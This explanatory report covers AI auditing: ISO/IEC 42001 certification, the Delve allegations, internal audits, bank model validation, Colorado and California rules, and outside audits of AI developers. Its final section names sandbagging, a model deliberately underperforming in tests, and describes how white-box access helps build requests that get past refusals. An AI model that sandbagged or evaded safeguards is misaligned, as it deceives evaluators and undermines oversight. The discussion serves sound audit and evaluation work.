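For the *risk assessment*, the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. In a separate *impact assessment*, it examines the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The two can raise different concerns. A supplier might start its risk assessment with the possibility of a large customer cancelling after bad press, but its impact assessment has to cover the applicants who never get an interview, even if no customer complains.

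The company then chooses its *controls*, the measures it uses to limit each risk. For example, it might require a second engineer to review a new model version's test results before anyone releases it. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The online index *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists the objectives as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. As Mohandas explains, a company doesn't have to adopt every control, but it must write a *statement of applicability* that justifies each one it includes or leaves out. It can also add its own controls. A buyer will usually learn more from this statement than from the certificate.

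The company must also carry out internal audits of the management system, and top management must review how well it works. If the company finds a *nonconformity*, meaning a requirement it hasn't met, it must correct the problem and deal with its cause.

Nearly all of these requirements concern how the company makes and records decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between men's and women's interview rates. A standard meant for every kind of organisation could hardly set such limits, but this means that the company seeking the certificate decides the numbers that matter most to applicants.

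### One certification from start to finish

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. IAS, an accreditation body, summarises the certification steps in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

Suppose the supplier applies for a certificate that does cover the ranking system. It tells the certifier about its proposed scope, its sites and staff, any outsourced work, and any consultant who helped it prepare. The certifier checks that it has the right expertise and works out how long the audit should take based on the company's complexity and risks.

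*Stage 1* is a readiness review. The auditors read the main documents, such as the AI policy, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability. They also check that the supplier understands the standard and is planning and carrying out its internal audits and management reviews. If the supplier has put off its first internal audit until next year, the auditors will raise this as a concern, and the certifier may delay the next stage.

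In *Stage 2*, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe, and whether it works. They interview staff, watch them work and look at records. If the supplier's procedure calls for a bias test before every release, the auditors might choose several releases from the past year, ask for the test report and approval for each, and ask the engineers what they did when a test failed. They might also follow a few customer complaints from arrival to resolution.

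The auditors see only a sample, so they can easily miss things. If the supplier released 40 versions in a year and skipped the bias test on four of them, competent auditors who picked five releases at random would have about a 57% chance of missing all four (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36)). The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling. ISO's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2011), an earlier edition of the certifiers' standard, states that an audit can't guarantee complete conformity and that the client is responsible for conformity.

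Suppose the auditors find an untested release. They record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. The supplier investigates and learns that engineers skip the test when a customer needs an urgent fix. It changes its release software to block any version without a test report.

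The certifier can't issue the certificate until it has closed any major nonconformity. Roughly, a nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

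The certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier carries out a *surveillance audit* at least once every calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. According to *The Three-Year Certification Cycle*, a guide from the certification company Amtivo, the auditor checks earlier nonconformities, new activities and whether the management system still works. At the supplier, this could mean trying to release an untested version to see whether the software blocks it. Before renewal, the certifier carries out an audit about as detailed as stage 2. Between visits, the supplier could release dozens of versions that no outsider examines.

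### Who may issue the certificate

In July 2025 ISO published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules for certifiers. Accreditation bodies can also use it to assess certifiers.

Under these rules, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information. The client still pays the certifier.

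Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment. These requirements are sensible for checking whether the supplier ran its bias test, but one year of AI experience seems like little preparation for judging the quality of the test.

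Audit team leaders normally need to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because experienced leaders were bound to be scarce at first, three information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. An audit of the ranking system in 2026 could therefore have a leader whose qualifying audits were all in information security.

A client may also withhold source code, raw data or other confidential material. The client has to tell the certifier beforehand, and the certifier decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until they agree on access. This reasonably protects trade secrets, but a certificate can be valid even if the auditors never saw the training data. A customer should ask the supplier what it withheld.

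The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified.

### A valid certificate and a bad ranking system

A *product certificate* would cover the ranking system itself. The certifier would need requirements for the product, such as a maximum error rate on a particular set of applications, and evidence that the product met them. A different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, governs bodies that certify products. ISO allows them to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of their evidence, but they still have to assess the product.

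The supplier could follow every procedure and still sell a poor product. Suppose its risk criteria allow a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the interview rates of equally qualified men and women. Its engineers test the new model and find that it would send 30% of the men and 18% of the women to interview. The 12-point gap is within the limit, so they record it and a manager approves the release. The impact assessment notes that some women may lose opportunities. The auditors find complete records and no departure from procedure.

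A good auditor might ask how a 15-point limit fits with the supplier's commitment to meet applicable requirements, which include anti-discrimination law. The supplier could answer that its lawyers had reviewed the limit. The auditor would then have to decide whether the process for setting the limit was adequate, and the supplier could pass that test much more easily than a test of whether the limit was fair.

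The system could also rank people badly for reasons that the supplier's records wouldn't show. For example, the recruiters it imitates may have judged candidates poorly, or the employer may have chosen a bad cut-off score. The supplier's certificate doesn't cover the employer's decisions.

Management-system certification has one advantage for AI. A product test applies only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace within weeks, while a working management system applies to each new version and makes someone responsible for noticing when results get worse. In the example, it at least produced a written record of the 12-point gap and of who accepted it, which regulators or a court could use. A customer that wants to know whether the ranking system is good enough should ask for that record and for product evidence as well as the certificate.

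### Why companies want it

Customers can require the certificate, although no law does. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine *Inc.*, reports that meeting established security and privacy standards can decide who wins a contract with a government or large company. ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably has the same effect. A large employer may buy from hundreds of software suppliers and can't send its own auditors to each, so it asks for a certificate. A small supplier may find one audit cheaper than answering a different questionnaire from every customer.

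Preparing for regulation is another plausible motive. The risk assessments, test reports and incident records that a company keeps for ISO/IEC 42001 will help it write the documents that the EU AI Act requires. However, the certificate doesn't establish compliance with the Act. IAS states the general rule that "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit." The auditors check whether the company has a way of meeting its legal obligations but don't rule on whether it has met them.

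The Act also requires an assessment of each high-risk system against requirements for that system, but the system may fall outside the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Following the standard doesn't bring a presumption of conformity with the Act either. Buyers could easily think it does, because CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. However, the management-system standard that the Commission requested for the Act is EN 18286.

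### Does certification change how companies perform?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know its long-term effects. It came out in December 2023, so the earliest three-year certificates are only now coming up for renewal. Older standards for quality (ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family) and environmental management (ISO 14001) work in much the same way, and researchers have studied them for decades.

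Some of the results are encouraging. Levine and Toffel studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and wages also grew faster.

But companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to do so. *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002) compared 400 certified companies in the Basque Country with 400 uncertified ones. The certified companies were more profitable, but they had been so before certification, and the study found no improvement afterwards. Matching companies on size and industry, as the Californian study did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because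 good management is hard to see in the data.

Profit is also a poor measure of harm to outsiders. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) is more relevant to job applicants, because it examined whether factories obeyed pollution law. Among about 3,700 US facilities, joining ISO 14001 improved compliance, even after a statistical adjustment for facilities choosing whether to join. That is good evidence that a management standard can protect people who have no contract with the certified company. However, those factories also faced government inspectors and legal limits on emissions, and the ranking system's supplier faces nothing comparable under the AI Act yet.

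Researchers call it *decoupling* when a company adopts a standard on paper and carries on as before. Christmann and Taylor, in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), surveyed companies in China that held ISO 9000 certificates and found that some used the standard in daily work much more than others did. Companies were more likely to use it when customers monitored them and could punish them for not following it. It is hard to say how often companies adopt a standard only on paper, because surveys rely on them to describe their own conduct, and those that are pretending have little reason to admit it.

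There is less evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The outcome that matters most is how many attacks succeed, but companies often don't detect or report attacks. Profits and share prices are easier to study but poor substitutes.

Certification seems able to improve conduct when someone outside the company also checks the results, but the Basque study is a good reason not to assume that it does so by itself. The ranking system's supplier has much more reason to keep following its procedures between audits if it expects customers such as the employer to ask for test results, rather than only for the certificate.

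### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sold software for preparing compliance audits, of helping to produce audit reports without real audits. Delve, which had been valued at $300 million and claimed more than 1,000 customers, denied it. The accusations mainly concern SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's security controls, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that they also cover ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Delve's product listing on Amazon Web Services advertises support for ISO/IEC 42001 too, but the reported accusations don't identify any false certificate for that standard.

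The writer, who used the name DeepDelver and claimed to work for a former client, alleged that Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to Sherry, the post drew on what were said to be hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports, and pointed out that they described the effectiveness of one security procedure in identical words.

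Delve answered in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it doesn't issue reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It also said that its ready-made policies and meeting minutes were only starting points for customers to edit, and that reports based on the same standards would naturally share wording.

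That explanation is fair for identical descriptions of what a control is supposed to do, but less convincing for identical findings about how well the control worked at different companies. Delve also says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls, which is odd because the report is meant to record what the auditors found.

Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits, and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. He still called the accusations a mix of invention and selective evidence, and said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences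 to steal data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

None of this proves fraud, and Sherry reported speculation that the writer had links to a competitor. The most useful independent evidence came from a customer, the dictation software company Wispr Flow. It examined its own controls after the post appeared and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Researchers call this decoupling, and it can happen without anyone forging a document.

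The ISO/IEC 42006 ban on certifiers advising their clients would only partly address the risk. It applies to the certifier, but Delve was a separate company that prepared the customer's evidence and could also introduce the auditor. If such a company sends a certifier much of its business, the certifier has a reason not to examine the evidence closely.

IANS warns that legal liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. An employer buying the ranking system can reduce this risk with a few hours' work by confirming with the accreditation body that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, checking that the certificate's scope names the system, and reading the statement of applicability. It can then ask for the test report on the version it is about to buy, which a supplier whose procedures existed only on paper would struggle to provide.

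## How does an organisation audit its own AI?

The supplier's test report describes how the ranking system performed on the supplier's data. The employer has its own applicants, cut-off score and hiring results, so it has to check how the system works in its own recruitment. Large organisations usually split this work between three groups of staff, one of which carries out the *internal audit*.

### Who does what

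The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, calls this division the *three lines model*. The staff who run an activity manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set limits for them and challenge what they do. Internal auditors examine how well both groups do their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the managers they audit.

The employer's recruitment department runs the ranking system. The department first enters the system in an *inventory*, a list of every AI tool the organisation uses, with each tool's purpose, version, supplier and responsible manager. The inventory includes tools the organisation didn't buy, such as a chatbot that a recruiter uses to rank CVs, because nobody can check a tool they don't know about. The department also keeps the scores and interview decisions, and records each time a recruiter overrules a score and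 why.

The compliance team decides what recruiters may do with the scores. It might forbid automatic rejections, require a test before recruiters switch to a new version, and set the gap in interview rates that triggers an investigation. It also tests the system on the employer's own data. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women applied last year, and the employer interviewed the 200 people with the highest scores, 130 men (6.5%) and 70 women (3.5%). If scores were unrelated to sex, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. The calculation doesn't show what caused the gap, so the team could compare men and women with similar experience, or rescore the same applications with the career gaps filled in and see how much the difference shrinks.

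Internal auditors would normally check this work rather than repeat all of it. They would compare the inventory with software invoices to look for missing tools, recalculate part of the compliance team's test, and check that the team tested the version recruiters use. They would also ask what anyone did about the women's lower interview rate. If nobody acted, they would record a finding and agree with management on who will deal with it and by when. After the deadline, they would look for evidence that the fix worked, such as the next quarter's interview rates, and tell the board about anything overdue.

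A small employer won't have three departments, but someone from finance who had no part in choosing or running the system could do a simple version of the auditors' work.

### An internal audit in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues at Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, set out the best-known method for auditing an AI system from the inside. They drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance, where engineers and auditors have long had to document their work. Their method is for companies that develop AI, so in the hiring example the supplier would use it, preferably before selling the system. Each stage produces documents, which together form the audit report.

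| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | What they might find in the ranking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the intended use with the company's own principles, and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment | People returning from parental leave could lose interviews |
| Mapping | Work out who built which part, and interview them | Map of the people involved; field notes | Nobody is responsible for the program that reads CVs |
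| Artifact collection | Gather the records that the developers should have kept | Checklist; model cards; datasheets | Nobody recorded which employers the past applications came from |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart | Career gaps lower the score sharply |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | Plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report | The supplier should retrain the model before launch |

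A *model card* is a short description of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A *datasheet* describes a set of data, including what it is for and where it came from. The *design history file* collects the documents in one place, so that someone investigating a complaint years later can see who decided what.

The auditors also use *failure modes and effects analysis*, a technique from safety engineering. They list each way a part could fail, how likely the failure is, what its effects would be, how serious they are, and what would catch it. One entry for the ranking system might be that the CV reader skips the second column of a two-column CV. If the applicant's most recent job is in that column, the score falls, and nobody notices the error because recruiters never open low-scoring applications. A test of average accuracy could easily miss this, since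 most CVs have one column.

After the last stage, management decides whether to launch, change or abandon the product. Raji and colleagues accepted that the process would be slow, methodical and poorly suited to the fast pace of software development. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine.

The method has two weaknesses. Raji and colleagues demonstrated it only on invented cases, so the paper can't show that the method finds problems in practice. Also, because the auditors measure the product against the company's own principles, a company with vague principles will be hard to fail. The supplier in the previous section, with its 15-point limit on the gap between men and women, would have the same advantage here.

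### How practice has changed since 2020

Kim and colleagues later piloted an audit method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They designed it for outsiders but think a company's own staff could use it just as well. The method has a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, and a *maturity matrix*, a scoring guide for comparing the organisation's work with good practice. Besides engineers, the auditors interview leaders, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. At the employer, they would ask recruiters how they treat a low score, information that no document from the supplier can provide.

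External auditors now also use internal audits in their own work. If they only verify what the company has done, as Lam and colleagues prefer, they may never learn of a problem that company staff left out of their documents.

Official and professional guidance now focuses more on the organisation around the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the Institute of Internal Auditors revised its AI auditing framework in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 makes regular internal audits a condition of certification. But the biggest practical change is probably that so many organisations now buy AI rather than build it. When an employer buys a system, its auditor has to request any datasheet from the supplier at the artifact collection stage, and the contract determines whether the auditor will see it.

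### What banks do

Banks have checked their own statistical models for decades, because a bad model of who will repay a loan can cost them a lot of money. The most influential text on this is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. It is widely known as SR 11-7.

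The guidance relies on what the Federal Reserve and OCC call *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, so their pay shouldn't depend on the model's approval, and the competence to follow the mathematics. They also need influence, meaning the authority or standing to make the model's owner act. Many organisations probably overlook influence when they appoint an AI ethics reviewer.

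Banks put this into practice through *validation*, which has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions. For the ranking system, they would ask why past recruiters' choices should identify good staff.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* They check that the data going in is still accurate, that only approved people can change the code, and how the results compare with those of another model. They also study overrides. If recruiters often overrule the scores and make better choices when they do, the model needs work.
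- *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predictions with what happened, including in a period whose data the developers didn't use. A bank can wait a year and count the borrowers who defaulted.

The employer would find outcomes analysis difficult, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Lenders have the same trouble with refused borrowers. One remedy is to interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, say 50 a year, without telling the interviewers the scores. If the interviewers rate them about the same as high-scoring applicants, the system is doing little to identify stronger applicants. This takes a few weeks of interviewers' time, and no outside tester could do it without the employer's help.

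The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. A bank that found significant deficiencies was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them. The same duty applied to models bought from a supplier. The bank was to demand evidence of how the supplier had developed and tested the model, then check it against the bank's own results. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank could change the inputs slightly and see how the output changed. An employer could use the same approach with very little adaptation.

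Lam and colleagues give these evaluations as an example of internal audit, but banks separate validation from internal audit. The staff who control risk are responsible for validation, and internal auditors check whether the validators are independent, competent and on time. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that auditors who carry out some of the validation shouldn't assess the overall system of controls.

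### The rules that apply to banks now

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is much less demanding and no longer sets a yearly review. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

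The definition of model risk has narrowed too. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, including poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve now defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Wrongly refusing someone a loan harms the applicant, but under this definition it counts as model risk only if it also costs the bank money. Fair-lending law still protects the applicant. The banks' method was designed to protect the bank, which matters for any organisation that copies it for hiring.

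The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use such systems. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The examiners may judge a use by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

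The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. It suggests that banks adapt how often and how independently they check a system to how fast it changes, how much its answers vary and how far it depends on an outside supplier. Banks are also encouraged to watch for rare failures that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

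Only part of the older method would work well for generative AI. Suppose the ranking system used a large language model to read each application and score it out of 100. The inventory, the record of overrides and the comparison with later outcomes would all still work, because the system would still produce scores. Conceptual soundness would be the hardest part to check. A validator can ask why a credit model includes income, but nobody can give a comparable account of billions of learned values, and the employer's supplier may itself have rented the model from another company. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, comparison with another model may be more practical than examining the theory.

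If the model wrote a paragraph about each applicant instead, outcomes analysis would become harder too. A paragraph can't be checked against later events the way a prediction of default can, so people would have to agree on what makes one bad and grade a sample by hand. Bank validation therefore seems to suit generative models that score or classify, and to need a lot of new work for those that write or act. The regulators were right to admit that the old rules fit badly, but for most of 2026 they left banks with little to use instead.

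### Colorado's retreat

Few laws require a company that merely uses AI to examine itself in depth. Under the EU AI Act, most organisations that use a high-risk system will only have to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, went further. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it imposed a duty of reasonable care and required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and notices to the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination. The employer would have had to do much of the work described above every year. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* reports that the breadth of these requirements caused much of the concern among businesses.

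The act never took effect. Colorado postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, the replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

The remaining rules mostly give rights to individuals. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. After a rejection, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. A rejected applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the score. However, the employer must provide this review only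 "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 3,800 rejected applicants will probably argue that reviewing them isn't commercially reasonable.

The employer must also keep records that show its compliance, such as which version of the system it used, for three years. The supplier must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, which would help any internal auditor. The new law does not require the employer to compare the interview rates of men and women.

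Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and ArentFox Schiff put the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, which suggests very few inspections. The law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

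Employers in Colorado still have a reason to test. Anti-discrimination law applies in full, and complying with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim. A court will divide the fault between supplier and employer according to how much each contributed, and the act voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination. An employer that never checked its own interview rates would struggle to blame the supplier alone.

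### California's risk assessments

California still imposes a version of the duty that Colorado dropped. Regulations from the state's privacy agency, in force since January 2026, require larger businesses to carry out a *risk assessment* before using automated technology for significant decisions about people, including hiring. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026.

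The business must write down why it uses the system, what personal information goes in, what logic the system applies, what comes out, and how the output affects the decision. It then weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. Under the regulations, the harms a business can consider include unlawful discrimination. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The business must review the assessment at least every three years, and sooner after a material change.

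From April 2028, businesses must also send the agency summary information, with an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury, and the agency can demand the full assessment. An executive who has to sign is likely to ask harder questions than one who receives a copy. But the business still does the weighing itself, and the regulations set no maximum error rate or gap between groups.

The rules for automated decisions apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. An employer falls outside them if the recruiter understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. With the ranking system, an employer could truthfully call its process "human-led" because recruiters use their judgement on the 200 applications they read, even though the score in effect decides the other 3,800. An internal auditor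 could quickly establish whether the score is replacing human judgement by checking how many low-scoring applications anyone opened.

### How many organisations do this work

The available surveys suggest that most organisations have started on AI policies, but far fewer check whether anyone follows them. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, of which 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly audited for AI tools that staff used without permission, which implies about one in eight of all the organisations covered. Organisations that have had a breach may be worse run than others, so the share among organisations in general could be higher.

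AuditBoard, which sells software for audit and risk teams, surveyed more than 400 professionals in the field for *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025). A quarter reported a fully implemented AI governance programme. Asked what held them back, 44% named unclear ownership, 39% a lack of expertise and 34% limited resources. Fewer than 15% named a lack of tools, which is notable because AuditBoard sells them. Unclear ownership is the cheapest of these problems to fix, since it mainly takes a decision by senior management.

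Evidence from interviews is more limited. Kim and colleagues interviewed six practitioners about their method and learned that it has to adapt to the organisation and that timing matters. Problems are usually cheaper to fix early, but an auditor who arrives before the employer has chosen a cut-off score can't test its effect. They also observe that many organisations lack the capacity to design such a process themselves.

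### What insiders can see, and what managers can do about it

The case for internal audit is strongest when only the organisation can see the evidence. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report, describes how Amazon's own specialists had noticed by 2015 that an experimental recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They corrected for particular words but couldn't be sure that the model wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually disbanded the team. No outsider could have tested the tool at that stage. Outsiders also didn't hear about the problem until Reuters reported it in 2018, so other employers buying similar products before then couldn't learn from it.

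The same arrangement failed at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much one trading unit could lose. The unit was exceeding its risk limit at the time and wanted the new model quickly. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the reviewers had done only limited back-testing and may have been more willing to overlook flaws because of this pressure. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The unit later lost more than $6 billion. The trades caused the loss, but the faulty formula had made them look safer than they were.

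JPMorgan had competent reviewers, written procedures and a regulator, which is more than most employers have, but its reviewers lacked the influence to make a powerful department wait. Managers can also weaken an audit in gentler ways, such as limiting it to the model and leaving out the cut-off score, formally accepting a risk that falls on applicants, or letting the deadline for a fix pass. Lawyers may also advise against writing findings down, because a rejected applicant could later use them in court. This protects the employer in the short run but leaves the next auditor with nothing to follow up.

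The board can make these tactics harder by approving the audit's scope itself and asking management to list every finding it has declined to fix, with reasons. For the ranking system, the scope should run from the arrival of an application to the decision to interview, and include applicants nobody called. An employer loses the main advantage of doing its own audit if its auditors may examine only the supplier's model.

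## What can an outside auditor establish about an AI developer?

The supplier of the ranking system may have rented the language model inside it from a large developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If so, neither the supplier nor the employer can examine the model, which does most of the ranking, and both have to rely on what the developer says. An outside auditor can check some of the developer's statements, depending mostly on what the developer lets the auditor see. Outsiders have found a poorly supported argument and an understated figure in one developer's safety reports, but nobody can yet rule out that a developer is deliberately hiding something.

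### Four kinds of access

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. To find out whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, the auditor might write 500 requests for help and count how many answers contain working instructions. Cen and Alur point out that such tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice.

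If an auditor gets a model to produce one set of working instructions for an attack, that proves the model can help an attacker. Refusals are much weaker evidence that it can't. If the model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.6% of similar requests (3 divided by 500, a standard approximation). That could still mean nearly 6,000 harmful answers per million requests. The calculation also covers only the kinds of request that the auditor thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

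With *grey-box access*, the auditor also sees part of what happens inside the system. The auditor might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or test a version with the safety filters switched off. If the model refuses a request but assigns a 4% probability to starting its answer with "Sure", the auditor can tell from one attempt that the refusal is weak, instead of repeating the request dozens of times. Switching off the filters shows whether the model itself refuses or a separate program blocks its answers, which matters if some customers get a version without that program.

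*White-box access* lets the auditor examine and change everything in the model, including the numerical values it learned in training. The auditor can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to build a request that gets past the model's refusals. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model to check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that the refusals hide. This access also helps detect *sandbagging*, when a model does worse in a test than it could. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether it is unable to write an attack program or is able to but doesn't.

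Finally, auditors can ask for documents and staff interviews. These can reveal things that querying the model cannot, such as that a developer ran a test twelve times and published the best result, or that a manager overruled the safety team. But an auditor who has the records and no access to the model may be unable to tell whether a well-documented test was a good one.

### Are queries enough?

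*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to the model's internals and the developer's records, as well as the ability to query the model. Queries test the system as a whole, so an auditor who finds a fault often can't tell which part caused it or how to fix it. Good answers can also mislead, for instance if the model saw the test questions during training. Attacks that use the model's internals find failures faster than guesswork does, and an auditor who knows what the training data contained has a better idea of where to look for failures.

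Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret an audit that found no problems. Disclosing it would take almost no effort and would improve many published evaluations.

Cen and Alur would go beyond queries only where an audit needs it, partly because deeper access increases the risk of leaks. They disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems, because the access an audit needs depends mostly on what it has to prove. A few thousand queries are enough to show that the ranking system gives women's names lower scores. But the developers of the most capable models often claim that something is absent, such as the ability to help build a weapon, and queries are bad at proving that. Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access is stronger for those claims.

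Practice fell far short of this at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and that developers could strongly influence when an evaluation took place, what it covered and whether it was published.

### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share with auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to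 another, even unintentionally.

Attackers also target auditors. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the most capable AI models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models on METR's account. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody reached sensitive information, but calls both incidents near misses.

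Such incidents are a good argument against sending auditors a copy of a model, but a weaker one against letting them examine it under the developer's control. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads the other company's confidential files in an isolated workspace and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work in the developer's offices or on monitored computers. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

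The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that runs an evaluation inside secure hardware to keep each side's material hidden from the other. They have tried it only on small systems that nobody uses commercially.

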